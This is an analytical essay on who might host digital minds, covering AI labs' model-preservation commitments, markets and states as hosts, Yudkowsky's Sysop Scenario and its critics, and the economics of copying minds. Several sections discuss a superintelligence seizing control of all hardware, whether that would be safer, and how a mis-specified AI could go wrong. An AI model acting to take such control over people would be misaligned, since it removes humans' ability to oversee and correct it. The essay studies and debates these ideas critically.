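AI developers are today's nearest thing to hosts. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) of every model it releases or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*,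 said this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic later did more for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model retired on 5 January 2026 but stays available to paying users, and the company gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for an outlet. Anthropic made no such promise for its other models, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, after which requests to them fail, although the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. If they do, keeping their weights without running them is something like keeping them in an indefinite coma.

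### Many landlords

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations depend little on any single host. They rent hardware from suppliers whose competition keeps the rent close to the cost of building and powering the machines. Suppliers want the rent and have little reason to care about their tenants' opinions. In a later online exchange, Hanson compared server owners to landlords, who in most places have little power over their tenants because most would leave if asked for more than the going rate.

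Hanson's critics had two good replies. First, a landlord puts up with a fussy tenant because finding another takes time and money, whereas the owner of a server can fill a vacancy at once with another copy of its most productive worker. Second, modern landlords are weak partly because a government decides what they may do. Medieval lords made the law on their own land and often forbade their tenants to leave it. Hanson's comparison therefore works only if someone other than the host enforces a resident's right to move.

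Competition is also a poor protection against theft and secret abuse, because customers can punish a supplier only for what they find out. If a supplier sells a copy of Ruth to a company that wants cheap labour, the Ruth who pays the rent notices nothing and may recommend the supplier to her friends. The stolen copy can't switch suppliers because she isn't a customer. The market could protect her only if somebody inspected suppliers and published the findings, and if buyers of stolen minds feared prosecution.

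Having many suppliers even makes theft easier in one respect, because each extra copy is another that could leak. Suppose Ruth stores a backup with each of ten hosts, and each host has a 1% chance in a given year of losing its copy and a separate 1% chance of leaking it (illustrative figures). If the hosts fail independently, the chance that all ten lose her is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one leaks her is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. She could lower the risk of theft by encrypting the backups, although any machine that runs her must be able to read her. Real hosts also wouldn't be independent, since many would use the same chips and software, and one flaw could expose them all.

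The firms might also all be in the same city. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses the suggestion in Hanson's book that emulations might all live in a few giant cities, and warns that a few large bombs could kill the entire population. A resident who had spread herself across ten firms in one city would die with everyone else. Even without a war, whoever governed the city could tax or threaten all ten firms at once, so the state would have power over a market that seemed to have no ruler.

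### States

A state could become a host by building its own data centres, but it could do so more quickly by taking over a company's. Faggella expects this to happen through an agreement such as a large defence contract, which would not require soldiers. He adds that in China the government's ownership of technology companies already implies a similar arrangement. He also thinks that governments, particularly Western ones, are short of people who understand AI. A state with few experts might own the machines but still need the company's engineers to run them. The engineers would then have most of the control, even though the state would get most of the blame.

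States would want different things from their residents. A state could tax them or set them to work on its weapons, and unlike a landlord, it might also care what they believed. Bruno Maçães writes in *Masters of the Metaverse* that China's Communist Party has reason to fear virtual worlds, because a revolutionary party needs the masses to join in a common project and private fantasies would distract them. But he also sees why virtual worlds might attract the Party, since the state could build several levels of virtual reality, admit different groups to different levels, and tightly control who gets in. Residents couldn't compare what they saw there with the world outside, as people with bodies could, because they would have access only to the level the state had put them on.

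Bragg could take Linden to court because the judge did not work for Linden. Residents of a state's machines would be suing their host in its own courts. Such suits can succeed where judges are hard to remove and officials obey them, and people with bodies often win cases against their own governments. Voters can also restrain a state if the residents are among them or the other voters care about the residents. A state could instead leave hosting to companies and license and inspect them. It would then be better able to punish an abusive host than if it were the host.

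One state can't do this for the whole world, and a company that disliked its rules could move the machines abroad. Faggella doubts that intergovernmental organisations could gain control of the substrate, but he wants them to act as arbiters and stop anyone else from gaining too much of it. His model is the plan for a global minimum tax on multinational companies, which 138 countries endorsed. He admits that reaching even this agreement on a tax rate has been slow.

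### Owners who live inside

Residents might escape most of these problems by owning the machines they live on. They could save up and buy them, as Karnofsky's digital workers might, or receive them under a law like the one Sandberg proposed. As owners, they would have every reason to keep the machines running. But they would still need electricity, replacement parts, and robots or people with bodies to install the parts, so a hostile supplier or government could put pressure on them.

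Joint ownership doesn't settle who holds the passwords, since a million people can't all be administrators. The owners could split the master key. If ten members each held a part and it took seven parts to use the key, six corrupt members couldn't use it, but four could block an urgent repair. A harder problem is that the ten would be running on the machines, so anyone who gained access to the hardware would have a host's powers over all of them. It would be safer to give some parts to people elsewhere, either with bodies or on another host's machines, but the residents would no longer have sole control of their city.

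A cooperative can also mistreat its own members. In a simulated city, a majority that voted to run the minority at half speed could do it the same evening, and might need only one administrator to carry it out. In an ordinary democracy, the majority needs police, clerks and neighbours to go along with its decisions, and the minority can at least delay complying.

The same is true to some degree of every host so far. Companies and states act through employees, who can refuse an order, leak a document or quit. A superintelligent system that ran the machines might need no employees. Its makers could give it control of the hardware because they thought it would do the job better than they would, or it could take control without anyone being able to stop it. Either way, outsiders probably couldn't restrain it afterwards, and the residents would depend on the goals its makers had given it. Some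 people have nevertheless argued that it would be the safest host.

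## The case for one controller: the Sysop Scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument of this kind in 2001, while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that will help people and not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Most of the document is about goals and how to program them, but near the end Yudkowsky guesses what a Friendly AI would do with the world once it had become far more intelligent than its makers. He thinks it would probably become "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", and later for all of human space.

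Yudkowsky arrives at the idea of a single controller by considering the polises, the independent software communities in Greg Egan's *Diaspora*. The polises leave each other in peace, and Yudkowsky complains that Egan never explains why. He doubts that freedom, immortality and wealth would make everyone peaceful, and a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

### An operating system for matter

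On an ordinary computer, a program can't write to the disk directly. It has to send a request to the operating system, which blocks it if the file belongs to somebody else. In the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence does this job for all matter. Yudkowsky explains in a March 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, that you would own your computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) but control it through the Sysop's API, the set of requests that programs can make to the layer beneath them. If you tried to violate somebody's citizenship rights, you would get an error.

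Suppose Ruth owns a block of computronium. She asks for a private world with two moons and gets it. When she tries to read her neighbour's memories, she gets an error. She then creates a new mind in her own world and gets another error when she tries to torture it, even though she owns every atom involved. The same rules apply to physical objects. In Yudkowsky's example, a resident who hates interference can do anything he likes with a lump of matter until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he wants to show that a host can be all-powerful without being meddlesome.

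The rights would even protect a person you chose to become. Yudkowsky imagines a fan who wants to live as the heroine of the TV series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. The fan can take on Buffy's memories and personality, but must remember enough of the outside world to keep consenting, because Buffy would never agree to be stuck in her horrible world. A resident could forget the outside world completely only by becoming a character who would agree to forget it and would accept the true memories back afterwards.

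Communities could run their own virtual operating systems on top of the Sysop. Yudkowsky calls these "Sysop skins", though he doubts that anything so familiar will happen. People who preferred to keep their bodies might stay on Earth. He expects the Sysop to be present even there, to stop anyone from setting up a torture chamber or creating a "tormentable AI" on a home computer, but he hopes it will be unobtrusive.

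No resident could pause, copy, edit or deceive another without consent, but the Sysop could do any of these things to anyone. Yudkowsky thinks humans fear power because they live among other humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it. He sees no reason for a designed mind to share that tendency.

### If attack beats defence

One of Yudkowsky's two arguments is about war between hosts. Its strongest version goes like this:

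1. Each superintelligent AI becomes the host of its own polis, with whatever goals its makers chose.
2. Each new host has some chance of being an aggressor.
3. The best possible weapons beat the best possible defences.
4. Once there are enough hosts, one of them will be an aggressor, and it will destroy or absorb the others.
5. A single host that stops rivals from arising removes this danger, unless it is an aggressor itself.

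Yudkowsky compares the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each of n independent hosts has a chance p of being an aggressor, the chance that none is an aggressor is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for illustrative values.

| Independent hosts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
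| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |

If each host has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, a group of 69 has about a 50% chance of including at least one. For 500 hosts to have a 99% chance of peace, each could have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being an aggressor. The argument for a single controller can hold even if the Sysop is untrustworthy. A hundred hosts at 1% each have a 63% chance of including an aggressor, so a single host would be safer even if it had a 60% chance of being one.

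The calculation treats the hosts as independent, which they might not be. If all hundred ran the same carefully checked design, they might either all be peaceful or all be aggressors, and the chance of peace would be close to 99%, as with one host. The calculation also assumes that one aggressor can defeat all the others combined. Ninety-nine peaceful hosts might form an alliance, which should win unless attackers have an enormous advantage.

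Yudkowsky says that either attack or defence could have the advantage at the limits of technology. In his version of the card story, the aggressor takes only the people who aren't already protected by a superintelligence. The earlier polises survive, and the victims are latecomers and anyone who never joined a polis.

### If defence beats attack

Strong defences would stop the war, but Yudkowsky thinks they would create an even worse moral problem, for these reasons:

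1. Nobody outside a well-defended polis can break in.
2. Among many independent polises, at least one will have a ruling class that creates conscious minds and tortures them.
3. Nobody can rescue those minds.
4. A Sysop beneath every polis would refuse to carry out the torture, so no such place could exist.

He calls such a place a "hell polis", and imagines trillions of victims in one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 hosts with a billion minds each, and that each host has an independent 1% chance of being cruel. On average, ten hosts will be cruel and ten billion minds will suffer. The chance that nobody suffers is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose control is centralised, so that a single host runs all trillion minds and also has a 1% chance of being cruel. The expected number of victims is still ten billion, but there is now a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance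 that everybody does.

If p is the chance that each of many hosts is cruel and q is the chance that a single host would be, the expected share of minds under cruel hosts is p with many hosts and q with one. Centralisation therefore reduces expected suffering only if q is below p. It also makes the outcome all or nothing. If q equalled p, the expected number of victims would be the same either way, but people would still disagree about which to choose. Some would choose the single host because it offers a good chance of a world with no torture. Others would choose many hosts because someone would almost certainly survive to live decently.

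The hosts might not all hold the same number of minds, though. A cruel host could pack its machines with victims while kind hosts gave each mind more room. If 1% of hosts were cruel and each held ten times as many minds as a kind host, cruel hosts would hold about 9% of all minds. A single host would then be the safer choice if it were less than 9% likely to be cruel, which helps Yudkowsky's case.

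The Sysop must be much safer to satisfy the hell-polis argument than the war argument. If the alternative is a hundred hosts, each with a 1% chance of turning out badly, the war argument favours centralisation when the single host's chance is below 63%, but the hell-polis argument requires it to be below 1%. Someone who thinks attack and defence are equally likely to win could average the two and accept anything below 32%. However, averaging treats destruction and endless torture as equally bad, and many people would much rather be destroyed.

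q might be low because the people who build a single host could check it with far more care, whereas a divided world includes every host set up by somebody who wants a torture chamber. On the other hand, control of everything would attract the wrong people, and nobody outside could correct a mistake. Yudkowsky's point about evolution answers only the worry that power would corrupt the machine. A system that power doesn't corrupt could still have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that an AI rewarded for making humans smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces.

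If defences really hold, a Sysop would also have to take control before anyone else had built them, because it couldn't break into a hell polis that already existed. In Yudkowsky's sketch, this happens fast. The first Friendly superintelligence develops nanotechnology by the quickest route, becomes the Sysop, spreads its machines over the Earth and offers everyone a choice between staying and uploading, with an equal share of the Solar System for those who upload. But a team that expects to need such a head start has less time to check its work, which would raise q.

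### Sandberg and the enlightened despot

On 3 August 2001 Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Singularity Institute, asked a transhumanist mailing list what stable future was possible other than a Sysop or everyone's death. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, replied that "stable states are dead states". He thought a Sysop was the old idea of an enlightened despot, a well-meaning absolute ruler, in a science-fiction setting. Atkins (2001) answered him point by point that day under the same subject line.

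Sandberg's main objection is that a despot must know what everybody wants to rule well, and no human can know that. A superintelligence might, but Sandberg estimates that it would have to handle about as much information as the whole society processes. It would then be a large part of that society and would itself need watching. Whenever anything else became more complex, it would have to grow to keep ahead. So either the Sysop limits growth, or society ends up inside a system that spends most of its resources monitoring itself.

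Atkins replies that the Sysop needs to be only as intelligent as the most complex being under it. It would evaluate each new thing once and then store the "recipe". As the population spread, the Sysop could place copies of itself in different regions, so Atkins expects a fairly steady overhead, like electricity or government today. Storing recipes works for weapons, because a billion identical lasers need only one entry, but it works less well for people, since every resident is different and keeps changing.

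How much the Sysop needs to know also depends on its purpose. Sandberg's despot has to know everyone's preferences because he decides what they should have. A Sysop that only enforces a short list of prohibitions can ignore most of what people want, though it must still find out whether they consent to what others do to them. Sandberg returned to the problem in a February 2002 message, reproduced in *Re: Ventus quote* (Technotranscendence, 2002). He wrote that even a fully informed AI would have to solve an immense optimisation problem in real time. If it prevented every bad encounter, it might steer society into a comfortable position that led to something far worse later. Avoiding that would mean letting some bad encounters happen, and the Sysop would need more than a short list of prohibitions to judge which harms were worth allowing.

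Sandberg's other objection rests on a mathematical result: no general procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. He infers that there are probably threats that no finite computation could identify. A Sysop would have to either confine everyone to what it could prove safe, which most transhumanists would hate, or accept risks it couldn't assess. Atkins asks for an example of such a threat. He thinks the Sysop could find out what anything it met would do by simulating it, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop.

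Simulation isn't a full answer, because a program might behave well for a million years before attacking, and a shorter simulation would miss the attack. Atkins could have given a better reply, which is that an ordinary operating system protects other users' files without predicting what a program will do. It checks each request when the program makes it and refuses the forbidden ones. If the Sysop worked this way, Sandberg's undecidable programs could run indefinitely and their attacks would fail.

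The interface works best when the Sysop already recognises the victim as a person. When Ruth tries to read her neighbour's memories, the Sysop knows whose they are. When she runs a new program on her own computronium, the Sysop has to decide whether it is a game or a person in agony, and a list of owners won't help. It would have to know which computations are conscious, which philosophers still disagree about. The interface is therefore better at stopping wars than at preventing hell polises, although Yudkowsky proposed it for both.

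Sandberg also worries that the Sysop might run into something deadly while looking for dangers, and that everyone might then die because they had never been allowed to scatter. Atkins answers that a Friendly Sysop would warn everyone it could, and would give up the arrangement if it found a better one. But a warning is little use to residents who have no other hardware to run on.

Sandberg's alternative is "an eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen, people develop countermeasures, and the whole society keeps changing. He admits that this is messy and hard to analyse, and thinks simpler proposals are popular partly because people can grasp them. In his view, the Sysop is simple to describe only because all the complexity is hidden inside it. He also says the case for the Sysop rests on the debatable assumptions that certain technologies are instantly and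 thoroughly devastating and that the only remedy is to keep them in as few hands as possible.

Atkins is unpersuaded because, he argues, surviving the nuclear age so far doesn't show that people would survive a world in which six billion individuals each had far greater powers, and gambling on it isn't a plan. He compares the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules some things out without limiting what people build on top of it. He says the burden of proof is as much on Sandberg as on him.

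The physics behind Sandberg's phrase lends some support to Atkins's case. The standard example of self-organised criticality is a pile of sand to which somebody keeps adding grains. Most slides are small, and the pile recovers from them, but occasionally one runs across the whole pile. A society that behaved like this would learn from its small disasters but might not survive its largest one. Still, Sandberg has shown that "a Sysop or death" leaves out other possibilities. Societies have often found defences against new weapons without putting one ruler in charge of everything, and Atkins offers no proof that they couldn't do so again.

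### Supernovas and the perfect universe

The argument continued that December on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and his colleagues discussed these ideas. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, reminded Atkins that people also die in accidents. He recalled an actuary's estimate that if nobody died of disease, old age or violence, the average human lifespan would still be only about 600 years. He added that almost everyone would be dead by age 1,200. In fact, if the risk stayed constant, about 14% would still be alive. He wrote that a civilisation that hoped to last forever would also face supernovas, drifting clouds of dark matter and accidentally created black holes. He conceded that many of his examples were probably fantasy, but he expected there to be classes of risk that nobody had thought of.

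Atkins had said a Sysop wasn't meant to provide perfect safety. If it prevented 99.999% of bad things, it would be well worth having, and even 10% would be worth something. When it couldn't protect people, it could tell them so and let them choose what to do. Bone agrees that the goal is noble but questions whether it is practical. To warn people in time, the Sysop would have to simulate the world in great detail, and physics limits how accurate the simulation could be.

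He also points out that a world-sized machine running a whole civilisation would be more exposed to disaster than a swarm of small units spread through space. This is a good reason not to keep everyone in one place, but it doesn't count against having one controller, because a Sysop could run the swarm. The remaining danger is that the controller's mistakes would affect every unit, however far apart they were.

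Bone's other objection is harder to answer. Atkins had said that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible" within physical law. Bone replies that this is "underdefined", and that perhaps no definition could satisfy everyone. He says that safety and liberty conflict, and that even what counts as "safe" is subjective. Writing three months after the attacks of 11 September, he could point to the civil liberties that Americans were already losing because of fear.

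Yudkowsky's list of citizenship rights aims for less than a perfect universe, and people who disagree about the good life might still agree not to torture each other. But somebody has to define the rights. For example, one of Yudkowsky's short summaries of Friendliness is the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and someone would have to decide when a resident's stupidity is involuntary.

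Bone also finds the reasoning circular. Atkins had assured him that an AI that stayed Friendly would not develop into something "not worth the risks". That is true by definition, since an AI that did so wouldn't count as Friendly, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a Friendly AI. Bone still calls the project the best shot available.

### A lowest layer without a mind

Gordon Worley said in March 2001 that he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. He proposed a variant called the Unix Scenario. In the Unix operating system, "root" is the account with permission to do anything. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, reports that root in Worley's version is not a conscious process. The lowest layer enforces its rules much as gravity does.

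Yudkowsky thinks this version is less plausible than his own but easier for people to accept. Humans have always lived among other human minds, he says, and have good reason to fear the powerful ones. They therefore imagine a Sysop as a tribal chief who will boss them around, and feel safer with fixed rules. He considers this a mistake. A superintelligence with no interest in your private life wouldn't interfere with it, and nobody else could either. In his view, a nonhuman mind's motives could be as reliable as physical law.

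His comparison depends on how sure anyone can be of those motives. People trust gravity because centuries of testing have found no exceptions. A Sysop might leave everyone alone for centuries because it wanted to, and might stop if it wanted something else. An outsider who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell whether its motives would last. In a June 2002 discussion, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, one participant objected that absolute control of the hardware was evil whoever had it. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied by asking whether the laws of physics were evil too. The objector could have answered that nobody can use the laws of physics to punish him.

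A controller without a mind could not have a change of motive, and nobody could bribe, frighten or persuade it, but nobody could explain anything to it either. Protecting one resident's memory from another is mechanical, and existing computers already do it. Deciding whether the *Buffy* fan still consents, or whether Ruth's new program is suffering, takes judgement, so a mindless controller would need rules that anticipated every case. If the rules missed one, somebody would need a way to change them, and whoever had that power would be the real host. A controller clever enough to handle every case would be making judgements whether or not it was conscious, so residents would again depend on how it made them.

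### From proposal to prediction

Yudkowsky first presented the Sysop as a goal rather than a prediction. In a thread from September 2000, *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky says that a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights" is the best world he can attempt to create. By March 2001 he had changed the description. When Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop mutated over an endless future, Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that nobody would program a Sysop. It would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided for itself that acting as Sysop was the best way to be Friendly.

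In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky says he would lose his reason for expecting a Sysop if somebody showed that neither the war between hosts nor the hell polis was a real problem, or that a Sysop wouldn't help. He also treats "no one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim. If it were true, a Friendly AI would discover this and leave humanity with many independent civilisations.

The institute had also grown wary of the word "Sysop". Atkins told Sandberg in August 2001 that it had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website "months ago" and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". The June edition of *Creating Friendly AI* uses both terms. The Transition Guide is the first Friendly superintelligence, which helps humanity through the change, and the Sysop is what Yudkowsky expected it to become. In December Yudkowsky called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*",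 and said it was useful only because it showed that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one possible solution.

This distinction doesn't relieve the programmers of as much responsibility as it seems to. If they expect their AI to take control of the Solar System and switch it on anyway, they have made a decision, even if they leave the details to the AI. But the distinction does mean that criticism of the Sysop isn't automatically criticism of Friendly AI, since a Friendly AI might choose a different arrangement.

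In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) moved the choice further from the programmers. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. This process would only be a starting point, and it could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want. Yudkowsky guessed that a good result would be a set of background rules that worked like laws of nature, were few enough for anyone to learn, and left the details of people's lives alone.

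That guess resembles the Sysop, but without guaranteed citizenship rights. Yudkowsky says he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, and that he is no longer sure. He declines to write a bill of rights into the starting process because he thinks that if he drafted ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce such a bill anyway.

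Yudkowsky himself describes how this could fail. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the rest might adopt a rule that let anybody with computing power do anything with it. Under that rule, creating innocent minds and torturing them would be legal, and so would the hell polis. Yudkowsky sees no way to exclude this without the programmers taking over the world. He offers two possible safeguards: the programmers can refuse to switch the system on, or they can appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no.

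He later imagined an even less visible controller. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that a beneficial superintelligence ought to set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer need it. He adds that he isn't entitled to program this preference into a Friendly AI. If the superintelligence did vanish, the rules would have to hold without it, and the world would then run on Worley's mindless root.

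Yudkowsky now calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) contrasts this with his earlier proposal for a Sysop. It is a blog post by someone who heard him present that idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The blogger thinks both positions make the same mistake, because each tries to settle the future by decree. Both also respond to the fear that one bad superintelligence could destroy everyone else. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that a good one would arrive first and prevent this. Someone who fears this but no longer has that hope has to stop everybody from building one. To enforce a ban, governments would need to know what was running in every large data centre on Earth, and so would take on part of the Sysop's job.

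## Welfare, shares of computation and copying

A host that never harmed anybody would still have to decide how much of its hardware each resident gets. Suppose that a mind costs c operations a second at human speed, and that resident i runs at s_i times human speed. If the host's machines can perform C operations a second, then

c × s_1 + c × s_2 + … + c × s_n ≤ C

so the residents' speeds can't add up to more than C/c. For the city of a million residents, at 10^15 operations each, C/c is one million. The machines can therefore produce at most a million years of subjective life in each calendar year, however the host divides them. If it let in another million people, it would produce no extra experience. Everyone would just live half as fast.

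If 5,000 residents of the full city paid to run at 100 times human speed, they would use half the machines, and the other 995,000 would have to run at about half speed. The simulated world needs computing power too. If the streets and weather took as many operations as the minds, the machines could run only half a million people at human speed. Residents can use less computing power by living in the same place, because the host has to compute a shared street only once.

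A resident whose simulation is slowed feels normal, but she earns less in a calendar year, her faster friends have moved on by the time she replies, and she will have experienced fewer years when the machines stop. A host short of processors might also pause residents to make room for newcomers, since a paused resident takes up only storage.

A superintelligent controller would also need hardware for itself. In May 2002 Eugen Leitl, who like Sandberg worried about how much computation it would take to monitor everybody, estimated that a Sysop would consume about 90% of all available resources. Yudkowsky disputed his reasoning, but also thought the figure hardly mattered. If the Solar System could hold 10^52 bytes, its citizens would still have 10^51, which he said would feel more like a 2% overhead. This makes sense if welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, since 51 is about 2% less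 than 52. A resident's welfare may depend on the size of her private world in this way. But if the goal is for as many people as possible to live, a 90% overhead means that only a tenth as many can.

### Founding shares

Copying could quickly fill any amount of hardware. In September 2000 Yudkowsky warned that if minds ran a million or a billion times faster than ours, and some still wanted to reproduce, they might use up the Solar System within hours. Someone replied in the same thread that building and transport have physical speed limits, however fast an AI can think. This objection holds for the Solar System, where even light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune. It applies less to a data centre with spare machines, where a copy needs only somewhere to run. If one mind and all its copies were copied every hour, there would be about a million of them after 20 hours.

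Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, had already proposed a remedy, which Hal Finney quotes in *Re: Land rights*. People would divide the resources of space equally, but only once, and parents would then provide for their offspring from their own shares. Drexler thought socialists could accept this because everyone would start equally rich, and libertarians because it violated nobody's property rights.

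*Creating Friendly AI* adds a minimum share for new citizens. Everyone alive at the founding who chooses to upload gets a six-billionth of the Solar System, based roughly on the world's population at the time. The Sysop doesn't divide everything again for each new mind, because Yudkowsky says humanity might then clone itself "into abject poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity". Instead, anyone who creates a new citizen must give them at least one *Minimum Living Space* (MLS), which might be enough computing power for a superhuman mind to run at full speed and form new memories until the universe ends, or until probes bring back more material from Alpha Centauri.

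Yudkowsky guessed in March 2001 that the MLS might become a unit of currency, about equivalent to a dollar, and that the Solar System should contain billions or even quadrillions of them for each living person. A copy wouldn't necessarily get as much processor time as the original. But creating someone with an urge to reproduce and giving her only one MLS would probably count as child abuse, so she might have to receive ten, or a thousand.

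Suppose Ruth's founding share is worth a million minimum spaces, and that she and all her copies always copy themselves at the same moment. After 19 doublings there are 524,288 of them, with just under two spaces each. A twentieth doubling would need 1,048,576 spaces, so the Sysop refuses it. The table gives the number of complete doublings for other illustrative shares.

| Minimum spaces in the founding share | Spaces each mind must have | Complete doublings |
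|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 | 19 |
| One million | 1,000 | 9 |
| One billion | 1 | 29 |
| One quadrillion | 1 | 49 |
| One quadrillion | 1,000 | 39 |

A share a billion times larger allows only 30 more doublings, so abundance doesn't protect the neighbours from someone who keeps copying. They are protected because the spaces for Ruth's copies must come out of her own share. A neighbour who makes no copies still has his million spaces when Ruth's descendants are down to two each.

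The copies may not think this is fair. Suppose Ruth makes one copy and gives her one space. Both remember receiving a million, but Ruth now has 999,999 and her copy has the legal minimum. In another post from March 2001, Yudkowsky writes that a new mind's position is "precisely symmetrical" with its creator's, so neither may command the other. The symmetry evidently doesn't extend to property. Ruth could avoid a quarrel by agreeing beforehand to split everything equally, but she would then give up half of what she owned each time she made a copy.

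The founding favours people alive on that day, since a child born a week later gets only what her parents choose to give. But Yudkowsky's rule limits how poor later generations can become, because no citizen could start with less than one MLS. In the same discussion, Robert Bradbury thought residents must never realise that they were getting an "ever decreasing slice" of the computing power. Lee Corbin asked why not, arguing that existing in a simulation is better than not existing at all.

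A rule that each new mind must get a full minimum space works only if every host enforces it. If one host doesn't, people who want to make a million copies with less space each will go there. The Sysop Scenario avoids this problem because it has only one host.

### When nobody restricts copying

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what might happen without such a rule. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to start without the original's spouse, job or paintings, but the lawyer may agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can even start in debt and repay the cost of her hardware. The lawyer and her copies keep accepting such offers until wages have fallen to the lowest they will work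 for. Even if most lawyers refuse, a few willing ones are enough to lower wages this far, because their copies can fill all the jobs.

Suppose that a lawyer earns $100,000 a year, that copies will work for $5,000, and that each doubling of the number of lawyers lowers the wage by 20%. The wage reaches $5,000 after 13 to 14 doublings, when there are about 11,000 times as many lawyers. Each earns a twentieth of the old wage, but together they earn about 550 times as much as before. Hanson likewise expects total wealth to rise while the typical worker gets poorer. People with bodies could gain overall if they owned shares in the firms that lend to copies, though they too would lose their wages.

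The lowest acceptable wage would fall over time. Investors would prefer to lend to capable people who would work for very little, and those people would soon make up most of the population. Hanson adds that someone could speed this up by changing a mind's values with drugs or torture and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't recommend it, and he suspects ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary. Wages would stop falling at subsistence, the point where living more poorly would reduce a worker's output so much that she couldn't afford even that poorer life. Workers would keep whatever rest made them more productive and give up the "frills".

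Hanson thinks these lives could still be worth living. A person who agrees to be copied expects the copy to be glad to exist, and he compares her to parents who choose the expense of children over a rich life of leisure. Competition also favours people who value life even when it is hard or short. Some copies would fail, run out of money and lose their hardware, but Hanson expects the people who come to dominate to see this as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

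The argument from consent is more convincing for the first copy than for the billionth. The first lawyer knows what a comfortable life is like and decides that a harder one is good enough. By the billionth copy, lenders have spent many generations choosing people who say yes, so her consent is poor evidence that her life is good. This doesn't show that her life is bad. Most people in history lived near subsistence, and many of them would have disagreed that they'd have been better off unborn.

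Even if the lives are worth living, it might be wrong to create them by making everyone poorer. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky asks whether happy regions of the universe should have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, so that unhappy people become a smaller fraction of the total. He seems to say no. He supposes that the universe is so large that everyone who could exist already exists somewhere, so extra babies don't receive a "gift of existence" that they would otherwise have missed. Someone who thinks the universe is smaller could accept Corbin's view instead.

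Hanson's argument also doesn't cover copies whose originals never agreed. He warns that an emulation who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". Even those who did agree would be very vulnerable to their hosts. A worker at subsistence has no savings, so if her host raises the rent by 1% and she can't find another host, she stops running.

Hanson would rather tax copies and compensate whoever loses from copying than ban it, though he notes that such a tax would take from poor copies to pay relatively rich people. He thinks a ban would only delay the fall to subsistence wages unless there were a world government or strong international agreements, and people might still copy themselves in secret. Preventing subsistence wages altogether would therefore require a rule that bound every host. People who care about welfare have a reason to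 want central control, but a controller with the power to guarantee everyone a minimum could also lower it.

### Minds that gain more from the same hardware

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom take Hanson's prediction seriously and add that redistribution might not cope with it. No government could afford to pay every digital mind an income if minds could copy themselves freely. They also worry that a host could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the latest model in its place, so huge numbers of minds might die young when they could have lived for centuries.

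Their main concern is with "super-beneficiaries", minds that would gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources. Such a mind might need fewer resources to run, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. It might also be happy nearly all the time, which natural selection did not favor in humans. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" of this kind in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. If the monster always gains more from your possessions than you lose by giving them up, a utilitarian should give it everything.

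Suppose that a host has a fixed amount of hardware and wants to maximise total welfare, and that each mind's welfare is proportional to its running time. If one kind of mind gets even 1% more welfare from each operation, the host should give that kind all the hardware. If extra running time brought each mind less and less benefit, the host would have a reason to spread the hardware around. But it could still raise the total by replacing other residents with copies of the more efficient kind.

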